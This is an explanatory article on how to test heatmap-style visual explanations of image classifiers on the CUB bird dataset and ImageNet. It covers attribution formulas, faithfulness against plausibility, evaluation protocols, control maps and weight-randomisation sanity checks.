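# Testing visual explanations of image classifiers on fine-grained and large-scale benchmarks

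## Visual explanations, the benchmarks and the missing answer key

An image classifier is a program that scores a photograph against every label on a fixed list and gives the label with the highest score as its answer. A visual explanation is an attempt to show why that label scored highest, usually by colouring the parts of the photograph that counted most towards it. Researchers have proposed many methods for producing visual explanations, and different methods can give quite different pictures for the same photograph and classifier. Anyone who wants to rely on an explanation therefore needs a way to test it. Classifiers are fairly simple to test because people have already recorded the right label for each test photograph, so one only has to count the matches. There is no such record of the right explanations, and it is doubtful that anyone could make one for ordinary photographs.

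A classifier trained on 200 bird species might label a photograph of a small, streaked brown bird on a branch "song sparrow" with a probability of 0.83. A second program then returns a copy of the photograph with a red patch over the bird's breast, fading to blue towards the edges. This overlay is a heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, and it gives each pixel or region a score for its importance to a class. The procedure that computes the heatmap is an attribution method, and the class whose score it explains (here song sparrow) is the target class. The classifier may have recognised the bird by the streaks on its breast, as the red patch suggests, or it may have relied on the tail or the branch and the attribution method put the red in the wrong place.

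### How attribution methods compute a heatmap

Researchers developed the main visual explanation methods for convolutional neural networks. These networks pass an image through a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters over the previous layer's output. Each layer produces a set of feature maps, grids of numbers that show where in the image a certain pattern occurs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) found that an early layer responds to corners and edges, while a later one has feature maps for dog faces and birds' legs. The final layer combines these features into one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

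The simplest heatmap uses the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when a pixel changes by a tiny amount. Let $S_c(I)$ be the score of class $c$ on image $I$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take the derivative of this score at the photograph $I_0$ and keep, for each pixel, the largest magnitude among its three colour values:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_{k}\,|w_{ijk}|$$

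Here $M$ is the heatmap, $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column, and $k$ runs over red, green and blue. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives all the derivatives at once. The method is justified by analogy with a linear model. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but very close to $I_0$ it can be approximated by one. The heatmap therefore shows only which pixels need the smallest change to move the score the most, and these may not be the pixels that led the network to label the image a sparrow.

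Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a single variable how the two questions come apart. Their function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ no credit at all, although $x$ is the only thing that lifted the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from an empty starting image $x'$ to the photograph $x$:

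$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the integral is 0.5. The attribution is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole rise in output. In general, the attributions of all the pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property known as completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

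The starting image is usually black. The fill value, which papers often call the baseline, is whatever replaces the missing pixels, such as black, grey, blur or noise. Because of the factor $(x_i - x_i')$, a pure black pixel gets an attribution of zero against a black fill, so a bird's black cap can get no attribution even if the classifier relies on it. The attribution also depends on the path from the starting image. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) moved a bump in a two-dimensional test function around a circle. The Integrated Gradients attribution changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line from the starting point to the point being explained, even though the function had not changed near the explained point.

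Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) stops the backward pass early, usually at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, reason that this layer offers the best compromise between meaningful patterns and a remaining sense of place. Each of its feature maps $A_k$ gets a weight $a_k$, namely the gradient of the class score $S_c$ averaged over the $Z$ cells $p$ of the map. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, and the function ReLU sets negative values to zero:

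$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(p)}, \qquad L(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_k\, A_k(p)\Big)$$

Suppose there are only two feature maps, one that responds to streaks, with weight 0.5, and one that responds to leaves, with weight −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 3 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. A cell where their values are 1 and 6 gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.7, which is set to 0.

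Grad-CAM heatmaps have low resolution. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that for a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, the last layer typically has only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells. Each cell then covers a square 32 or 16 pixels wide, and the smooth red blob in a published figure comes from stretching this small grid over the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own example, a photograph that the network labels "tiger cat". The heatmap clearly shows where the cat is, but not why the network predicted that particular type of cat.

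Other methods cover part of the photograph and record how the score changes, without examining the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and noted the probability of the correct class at each position, a procedure now known as occlusion. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, when the square hid the dog's face but left the ball in view, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car with lettering on it, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. The most active part of a network is evidently not a reliable indicator of what determines its output.

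A single square has a weakness of its own: if the head and the wing would each suffice to identify a bird, hiding either of them changes little. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, darken random combinations of regions instead. Each mask begins as a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, with equal chances for both, which the program enlarges smoothly to the size of the image and shifts by a random number of pixels. The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is the average score over the masks that leave it visible, which the program estimates from $N$ masks:

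$$R(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{qN}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P_n\, M_n(\lambda)$$

In this formula $P_n$ is the probability of the target class when mask $M_n$ covers the image, and $M_n(\lambda)$ is the visibility of pixel $\lambda$ under that mask, from 0 to 1. Dividing by $q$, the average visibility of a pixel (here one half), corrects for the masks that hide it. If the probability for the sparrow photograph averages 0.6 under masks that show the breast and 0.2 under masks that hide it, the breast scores 0.6. A patch of sky that makes no difference scores the overall average of 0.4, not zero, so only the differences between scores within a heatmap are meaningful. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per photograph for one network and 8,000 for another, and some of their heatmaps were still noisy. But the method works on any classifier that accepts an image and returns a score, regardless of its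 internal structure.

Visual explanations can take forms other than heatmaps. Some classifiers support a label by comparing parts of the image with prototypes, which are learned patches or features. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) displays each prototype as the ten training patches that match it best. Other explanations use a contrasting image, either a similar bird of another species or an altered version of the same photograph, to show what would have changed the label. Concept models explain a label through named traits, such as a streaked breast, and some systems write a sentence giving the reason.

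### The photographs and what people have marked on them

Researchers mostly test these methods on datasets that others built to train and compare classifiers. The large-scale dataset is ImageNet, which holds over 14 million hand-labelled images in more than 20,000 categories, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Work on explanations generally uses a subset with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million images. An annual competition that began in 2010 used this subset and drew more than fifty institutions, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The winner's top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is missing from the classifier's five best guesses, fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017. A trained person's error rate on the same task is about 5%. The organisers retired the classification contest,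 but researchers still use ImageNet to test explanations. In June 2026, Murphy and Shrestha evaluated their method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class.

Besides labels, ImageNet has bounding boxes, rectangles around the object, because the competition included a task in which entrants had to locate the object as well as name it. A box outlines an object only crudely; around a bird with spread wings, much of the rectangle is sky. *Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation* (2021) introduced the ImageNet-S dataset and provides 50,000 segmentation annotations for evaluation, which mark the object pixel by pixel.

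Fine-grained recognition means telling apart classes that look alike. Its standard dataset is CUB-200-2011, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph comes with a bounding box, the locations of 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes, according to Caltech, which hosts the dataset. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, reports that several paid online workers on Mechanical Turk filtered the images and annotations. TensorFlow's catalogue gives the usual split as 5,994 photographs for training and 5,794 for testing, or about 30 training photographs per species, compared with roughly 1,200 per class in ImageNet.

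Because CUB has so few photographs, researchers commonly start with a network trained on ImageNet and train it further on CUB. Caltech urges caution because some CUB photographs also appear in ImageNet, so the network may already have been trained on part of the test set. An evaluator who ignores this overlap could end up explaining how the classifier handles photographs it was trained on, which may differ from how it handles new ones.

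Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) and Stanford Cars (196 car models) involve the same kind of task with other objects. CUB's part locations are the main reason to prefer it for tests that require the position of the beak or the wing.

A heatmap has to be more precise to be informative on fine-grained benchmarks than on ImageNet, where finding the right object is already useful. Selvaraju and colleagues use a photograph that contains both a cat and a dog, and their heatmap for the cat class covers the cat while the one for the dog class covers the dog. An older method, Guided Backpropagation, gave nearly the same picture for both classes. A typical bird photograph has only one bird, often near the middle, and almost any reasonable heatmap will cover it. The feature that distinguishes a song sparrow from its close relatives is much smaller, perhaps a dark spot in the middle of the breast. If this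 spot is 12 pixels across, it fits inside a single cell of the Grad-CAM grid. A heatmap can then locate the bird correctly without showing whether the classifier used the spot. The heatmap for a rival sparrow species would probably cover the same bird.

Fine-grained and large-scale benchmarks overlap somewhat, since ImageNet also has classes that look like others, such as Pomeranians and tiger cats. An average score over all 1,000 classes can hide poor results on these look-alikes.

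### Where the object is and what the classifier used

Boxes, masks and part locations record where something is in the photograph. Using them as an answer key for explanations requires assuming that a well-trained classifier bases its predictions on the object itself, an assumption that Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) state openly in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*. The assumption is often reasonable, but it presupposes what the explanation is meant to find out.

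A correct heatmap can easily include pixels outside the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier has learned that roads go with cars, a correct heatmap will mark the road, and a score based on the car's bounding box will penalise it. Sundararajan and colleagues found that their heatmap for a cabbage butterfly also marked pixels on the leaf beneath it, and they accept that the surroundings may have contributed to the label. Birds are a particularly doubtful case because some species nearly always appear against the same background. Domeniconi and colleagues argue that if a species is only ever photographed in trees, no outline of the bird can serve as the correct explanation, because the classifier may well be using the trees.

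The same paper uses a hypothetical medical example to show how badly an annotation can mislead. A classifier has to decide whether an X-ray shows a tumour, but every training image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. The classifier learns to detect the cross because that is much easier. An accurate heatmap for this classifier is red on the cross and blank over the tumour. It would look like a failure to a doctor and score zero on a test that counts how much red falls inside the tumour's outline. A false heatmap centred on the tumour would satisfy the doctor and get full marks. Yet the hospital most needs to see the accurate heatmap, because the classifier will go wrong as soon as it receives images without the cross.

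On real data the evaluator does not know about the cross, so they cannot tell which of these situations a low score reflects. Murphy and Shrestha computed the share of positive attribution that falls inside the ImageNet-S mask. For the plain gradient on ResNet-50, a widely used network, the share was 49%. The rest may be noise from the attribution method, or the network may have used the background. They therefore treat the share as a measure of how well the heatmap aligns with the object, and use separate tests for whether the heatmap reflects the network's behaviour.

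Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this difficulty early. No empirical test they could think of separated errors of the classifier from errors of the attribution method, and tests that alter the image added a third source of error, the alteration itself. They turned instead to axioms, properties that any sound method should have. One axiom requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions, even if their internal structure differs. Axioms can rule out a method, but several methods may satisfy them all, and they cannot show that the heatmap for a particular sparrow is right.

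Being able to inspect every number in a classifier does not settle which explanation of its output is correct, as a small function from the same paper shows. Let the output be the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and let the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, so that the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ determines the output all along the straight path between those points. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, raises the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the results. Whichever input moves second gets the credit, so each ends up with one half. Both sets of attributions add up to the change in the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of them seems "somewhat subjective".

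The function has two inputs and no hidden parts, yet there is more than one defensible answer to what was responsible for the output. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Before scoring a heatmap, an evaluator therefore has to say whether it is meant to reflect what the classifier used (faithfulness), match what a person would point to (plausibility), or help somebody do a task better (usefulness). The heatmap on the cross is faithful but not plausible.

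## Deciding what a good explanation must do

Researchers disagree about whether faithfulness, plausibility or usefulness should come first. The right choice depends on what somebody wants to do with the explanation.

### The case for each standard

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for faithfulness with a courtroom example. A judge receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge will weigh reasons that the program never used. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case, because an explanation that looked odd might at least have put the judge on guard.

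An explanation can predict a program's output well and still misdescribe how the program works. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) imagines a program that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a simpler model could reproduce most of the predictions with the rule that black defendants will be arrested, even though the original program doesn't use race.

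Rudin goes further and argues that every explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would be the model itself. If one explanation in ten is wrong and nobody knows which, people cannot trust any of them. She recommends using models simple enough to need no separate explanation, at least for high-stakes decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that perfect faithfulness is unattainable and call it a "unicorn", but they propose judging faithfulness by degree. A method might be faithful enough on some tasks, or on some groups of similar inputs, to be worth using there. On a bird classifier, it might work for gulls but fail for sparrows. The disagreement depends largely on whether tests can show where a method fails, because Rudin's objection is much weaker if they can.

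The argument for plausibility is that people can only use what they recognise. A scatter of red dots may be an exact picture of the gradient and still mean nothing to a birdwatcher. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, argue that faithfulness alone is not enough. To test plausibility, they compared their heatmaps with records of where people looked while identifying the architectural style of Mexican buildings. To test faithfulness, they measured how the classifier's output changed when they altered the important regions. The version of their method that takes the target class into account ranked first of seven methods on all four gaze measures and all five output measures. The two standards did not conflict on these photographs, although the top-ranked heatmaps had a correlation of only 0.49 with the gaze records.

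However, a classifier need not reason as people do. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a program to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, with 65.7% accuracy. When they blanked out the questions, the program gave the same answer in 64% of cases. A faithful explanation of many of those answers would give the question little weight, which a human reader would find absurd. Agreement with people is therefore desirable alongside faithfulness but cannot replace it.

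In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people often want explanations because nobody can write down everything the system should do. The developers of a driverless car, for instance, cannot list every situation in which it might fail. An explanation should then help people notice what the specification left out, so the natural test is whether people who have it find more errors or make better diagnoses. They suggest comparing the explanation with ones written by people, to show how much a good explanation could help.

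An explanation can help users even if it doesn't reflect the classifier's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional text system that highlights random meaningful words when the program is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. An image version for bird photos would colour random parts of the bird red for correct labels and random parts of the background red for incorrect ones. Users would learn to distrust any label with a red background, and their decisions would improve, although the coloured regions had nothing to do with the classifier's reasoning. That might satisfy someone who only wants to know when to accept a label, but an engineer trying to repair the classifier would look in the wrong places. Whether more faithful explanations generally help people more has to be tested by experiment. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and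 colleagues (2026) tested 200 participants, using time series instead of images, and found that only the larger losses of correctness clearly did harm.

All three standards apply to a well-known case discussed in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), in which a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A heatmap that marks the snow is faithful but not plausible, like the heatmap on the cross in the X-ray. Its usefulness depends on the user. An engineer learns that the training photographs are at fault, while a student who wants to tell the two animals apart learns nothing about either.

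### Levels of evaluation and properties of explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation by how close the test comes to real use. Application-grounded evaluation has experts do their actual work, for example ornithologists checking the labels in a bird survey. It gives the strongest evidence of usefulness and costs the most. Human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting the classifier's output from the photograph and the heatmap. The correct answer is the classifier's actual output, even when that output is wrong about the bird. Functionally-grounded evaluation computes a score without human participants.

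Computed scores can be calculated for thousands of images, but they are only proxies. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, or while a method is still immature. They also hold that an evaluation should match the claim it supports. Testing whether a heatmap helps ornithologists requires ornithologists. Testing whether it reflects what the classifier used does not, and their judgments would probably measure plausibility instead.

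Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked convincing. Of all the papers, 58% reported some quantitative evaluation and 22% ran a study with people. Fewer than a quarter of those studies used experts in the field, which is about one paper in twenty overall.

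The same review breaks the quality of an explanation down into twelve properties. Applied to a heatmap, they come to roughly the following:

| Property | Meaning for a heatmap |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The marked regions are the ones the classifier used |
| Completeness | The marked regions account for the whole output |
| Consistency | The same image and classifier always give the same heatmap |
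| Continuity | Nearly identical images give nearly identical heatmaps |
| Contrastivity | Heatmaps for different classes differ |
| Covariate complexity | The marked features are things a person can name, such as a beak |
| Compactness | The heatmap marks no more than a person can take in |
| Composition | The colours and layout are easy to read |
| Confidence | The heatmap comes with a measure of certainty |
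| Context | The heatmap suits the user's task and expertise |
| Coherence | The marked regions agree with what people know about the subject |
| Controllability | The user can adjust or correct the heatmap |

Correctness here means faithfulness, and coherence means plausibility. The table has no row for usefulness. Context is the closest criterion, but a heatmap can seem to suit a user's needs without improving the user's work.

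No method is likely to do well on all twelve, because some of them conflict. Correctness conflicts with coherence whenever the classifier relies on something people consider irrelevant, as with the snow. Completeness conflicts with compactness. A heatmap that marks one relevant pixel may be correct, but it leaves most of the output unexplained. Marking the whole photograph omits nothing but doesn't help the user. If a classifier recognises a sparrow by its breast, tail, bill and perch together, the evaluator has to decide how many of these the heatmap may omit. Nauta and colleagues report a proposal to get the content right first and then simplify it for the user.

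Continuity may also conflict with correctness. If Ju and colleagues are right, a network can give the same label to two inputs that look alike to a person, but through different internal computations. A faithful heatmap should then differ between the two inputs, and a continuity test would count that difference as a defect.

### Fixing the protocol before the test

After choosing a standard, an evaluator still has many decisions to make, and some of them can determine which method wins. Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods on a program that judges whether film reviews are positive, using tests that remove words and record the change in output. Leave-one-out came first when they deleted words, Marg when they replaced words with likely substitutes, and HEDGE when they blanked out the words rated unimportant. An evaluator who chose the removal procedure after seeing these results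 could have made any of the three come first, so evaluators should write down their decisions beforehand.

The protocol begins with a claim that could turn out to be false. For example, one could claim that covering the regions Grad-CAM marks lowers a bird classifier's output more than covering an equal area marked by a control map, which is a heatmap made without using the classifier, such as a round blob in the middle of the image. The protocol then names the result that would refute the claim, for instance an advantage over the blob that is too small to matter. "Grad-CAM explains bird classifiers well" is too vague to test because no particular result would contradict it.

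**The target class.** The predicted class and the true class differ when the classifier makes a mistake, such as labelling a song sparrow as a Lincoln's sparrow. The heatmap for Lincoln's sparrow is meant to explain that mistake, while the heatmap for song sparrow shows what evidence the classifier found for the label it did not choose. A test of faithfulness should normally use the predicted class, since that is the decision to be explained. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a method must work on wrong predictions as well as right ones, and they warn that tests built on correct answers can end up measuring what the classifier should have done. The true class is the better choice when the test compares heatmaps with an annotation, because the annotator outlined the object that the true label names.

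Leaving out the misclassified photographs avoids the choice, but then the results do not cover the classifier's errors. A classifier with 80% accuracy would mislabel about 1,160 of the 5,794 test photographs in CUB.

Rudin also warns against showing heatmaps only for the correct class. In her example, a photograph of a dog gives almost the same heatmap for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Anyone who saw only the husky heatmap would find the explanation sensible. Computing a second heatmap for an obviously wrong class takes little effort and exposes this fault.

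The protocol must also state whether the heatmap explains the class score or the probability that softmax computes from it. If only two sparrow species are in contention, with scores of 5 and 4, the first has a probability of 0.73. Covering a feature that both species share might lower both scores by 2, to 3 and 2. The probability would still be 0.73, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so the feature strongly affects the class score but not the probability. On fine-grained data, a test based on the score can therefore reward a heatmap for marking features that sparrow species share.

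A heatmap test always measures a method together with a particular classifier. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) tested eleven methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks: ResNet-50; ViT-Base, a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other; and CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. Guided Backpropagation had the best average rank over six measures on ResNet-50 and the worst on ViT-Base, probably because it changes how gradients pass through a network's ReLU units, and the standard ViT has none. Without ReLU units, the method is the same as the plain gradient, and the two had identical scores on four of the six measures.

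Other recent work tested similar models. Murphy and Shrestha used ResNet-50, and Ayyar and colleagues used Vision Transformers. The benchmark does not include ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers. ConvNeXt also has no ReLU units, so Guided Backpropagation would probably lose its lead there too, but any ranking of the other methods would be a guess. CLIP normally classifies an image by comparing it with written labels, but the benchmark's heatmaps were computed without CLIP's text encoder, so the results may not apply to that use. The benchmark's other datasets were medical, so it does not show how the methods compare on birds, dogs or cars.

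The name "ResNet-50" is also not specific enough, since the same design can have different trained weights. The benchmark gives the exact weights and software versions. The ten-item reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also covers the method's settings, including the fill value, the random seeds and any smoothing or clipping before display. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on such choices, so two heatmaps made with different choices may not measure the same thing.

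**The sample and the difference that counts.** The number of photographs depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. If the difference between two methods varies from photograph to photograph with standard deviation $\sigma$, a 95% confidence interval for the average difference extends a distance $h$ either side of the average, where

$$h = \frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{h}\right)^2$$

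and $n$ is the number of photographs. The benchmark's figures give an idea of the scale. One of its measures runs from 0 to 1 and tracks how quickly the class probability recovers as the important pixels return. On ResNet-50, the standard deviations were 0.19 for Grad-CAM and 0.23 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. If the two scores vary independently, $\sigma$ is the square root of 0.19² + 0.23², or about 0.30. An interval of 0.02 either side then takes about 855 photographs, and one of 0.01 takes about 3,420. Fewer will do if both methods tend to score high on the same photographs.

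A large enough sample will make almost any difference statistically significant, so the protocol must also specify how large a difference is worth acting on. That threshold depends on the purpose and cannot be derived from the formula. An evaluator who cannot justify a threshold should at least choose one before seeing the scores.

### A bird classifier and an ImageNet classifier

The two protocols below are examples. The first is for a team that wants to know what its bird classifier relies on before using it in a survey. The second is for a photo archive that wants to show visitors which object a label refers to.

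| | Bird classifier | ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Faithfulness | Plausibility |
| Claim | Covering the tenth of the photograph that Grad-CAM rates highest lowers the output more than covering the same area under a central blob | Grad-CAM puts a larger share of its positive scores inside the object's outline than a central blob does |
| Difference that counts | 0.05 in probability | 5 percentage points |
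| Refuting result | The whole 95% interval lies below 0.05 | The whole 95% interval lies below 5 points |
| Target class | Predicted species; separate results for misclassified photographs | True class, because the outline marks that object; separate results for misclassified photographs |
| Output explained | Probability | Class score |
| Classifier | ResNet-50 with named ImageNet weights, trained further on CUB; the team keeps the final weights | ViT-B/16 with named weights and software version |
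| Heatmap settings | Last convolutional layer; blur as fill value | Last transformer block; no smoothing beyond enlargement to image size |
| Sample | 1,000 CUB test photographs, five per species, none of them also in ImageNet | 1,000 photographs with ImageNet-S outlines, drawn at random across classes |

With 1,000 photographs and a standard deviation of 0.30, the interval in the bird test extends about 0.02 either side of the average. An average advantage of 0.03 over the blob would refute the claim, and one of 0.08 would support it. At 0.06 the interval would include 0.05, and the team would have to report the test as inconclusive. The 0.30 comes from a different measure on ImageNet, so the team should first estimate the spread on a few dozen bird photographs outside the sample and enlarge the sample if necessary.

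## Checking that the heatmap depends on the classifier

A heatmap cannot explain a classifier's output if it would look the same for a completely different classifier. Evaluators can check this before they measure faithfulness. The check needs no annotations or participants, only a second network for comparison. A method that fails is unsuitable for explaining the classifier. A method that passes may still be unsuitable, because its heatmaps can change with the classifier and still mark the wrong part of the image.

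### Control maps

A control map shows what score a method could get without using the classifier. The simplest control gives every pixel a random score. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) covered parts of breast MRI scans in the order of importance given by each heatmap and recorded how the classifier's confidence fell. A lower score means a faster fall and a better heatmap. With a black fill, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355. When they instead blocked the same regions inside the network's attention computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. Without the random control, Grad-CAM's two scores would look about equally good, but only the second is clearly better than chance.

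A centred blob is a stronger control for photographs, because a heatmap can overlap with many birds just by favouring the centre. The blob gives pixel $p$ the score $\exp(-\lVert p - c\rVert^2 / 2s^2)$, where $c$ is the centre of the image and $s$ is a width that the evaluator fixes in advance.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that the heatmaps of some attribution methods look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. They warn of confirmation bias. A person who sees the outline of a beak and a wing in a heatmap may take it for the reason the classifier chose the label.

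The most demanding control for bird photographs is probably a salient-object detector, a separate program trained to outline whatever stands out in an image. It would mark nearly the whole bird in a typical CUB photograph and give the same map for the label "song sparrow" as for "Lincoln's sparrow". A method that beats random scores but not this map may be showing only where the bird is. Researchers have also used such maps as controls in experiments with people. Trivial maps of all kinds can help expose weak metrics.

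### Resetting the weights

Adebayo and colleagues compute a heatmap from a trained network, replace the weights of its last layer with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again for the same photograph and class. They then randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain. On Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this takes 17 steps. In a variant of the test, they randomize one layer at a time and leave the others trained.

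At each step they measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original. One measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two heatmaps rank the pixels. If there are $n$ pixels without ties and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The result can depend heavily on whether the evaluator keeps the signs of the scores. Suppose a heatmap gives the breast 4, the wing 3, the branch −1 and the sky −2, and a reset reverses all four signs. The ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 become 4, 3, 2, 1, so the squared differences add up to 20 and the rank correlation is 1 − 120/60 = −1. If the evaluator drops the signs first, as many displays do, the two heatmaps are identical and the correlation is 1.

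The other main measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches at the same position in heatmaps $A$ and $B$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{b_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{b_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{b_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}_{AB}}{b_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

Here $m$ is the average score in a patch, $v$ is the variance, $\mathrm{cov}_{AB}$ is the covariance, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are small constants. Identical patches score 1. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient heatmaps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random maps to find out what unrelated heatmaps score. The average SSIM was 0.0003, and the rank correlations were just as close to zero.

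The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test because their heatmaps changed when the weights did. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its heatmap hardly changed when the upper layers were reset. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that heatmap by Grad-CAM's, also failed. On a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually the same heatmap with trained weights as with entirely random ones.

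A very small network shows how edges can appear without any training. Adebayo and colleagues consider a single 3 by 3 filter $w$, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient of the output $S$ at a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's response is at least zero, and 0 elsewhere. In an even patch of sky the response is the same everywhere, so all the pixels get the same gradient. Along the outline of a bird some of the nine values of $a$ switch, and the gradient changes. This happens with random weights as well as trained ones.

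Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, also keep the shape of the photograph for another reason. With a black fill, they give every black pixel a score of zero whatever the classifier's weights are, so a white digit on a black background always keeps its outline. Integrated Gradients failed the layer-by-layer test when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, but Sundararajan and Taly replied that it passes when the signs are included.

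### Why a lower similarity is not always better

Ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change when the classifier's weights are reset can place a method low even if it does well on a test of faithfulness. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, compared the two tests. To measure faithfulness, they blurred the regions that each heatmap rated highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network and divides it at each unit among that unit's inputs. LRP and Guided Backpropagation did poorly when the researchers reset the weights, but both clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in the blurring test.

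Part of the explanation is that noise lowers SSIM. If two patches are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the second factor of SSIM shrinks to $b_2/(b_2 + v_A + v_B)$, which is about 0.01 when both variances are 0.04 and $b_2$ is 0.0009. A method that returns random dots therefore gets an almost perfect score, since lower similarity counts as better here. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which lowers their similarity scores even where the noise has little to do with the network's output.

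The order of the resets also matters. Starting at the output leaves the lower layers trained for most of the test, and if these layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no weights in the upper layers can make that patch affect the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised only the upper layers of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the LRP heatmaps still marked the outline of a fish and left the lake surface blank. Strong features in the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units is at least five times as active as another group of the same size, and the next layer has random weights. One of the paper's theorems shows that the weaker group then has at most about a 6% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one.

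In ResNets, skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues reset one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, and the heatmap barely changed. A faithful heatmap should stay similar if the network's behaviour does. Binder and colleagues suggest that resetting layers from the input end might be more informative, because it removes the strong features first.

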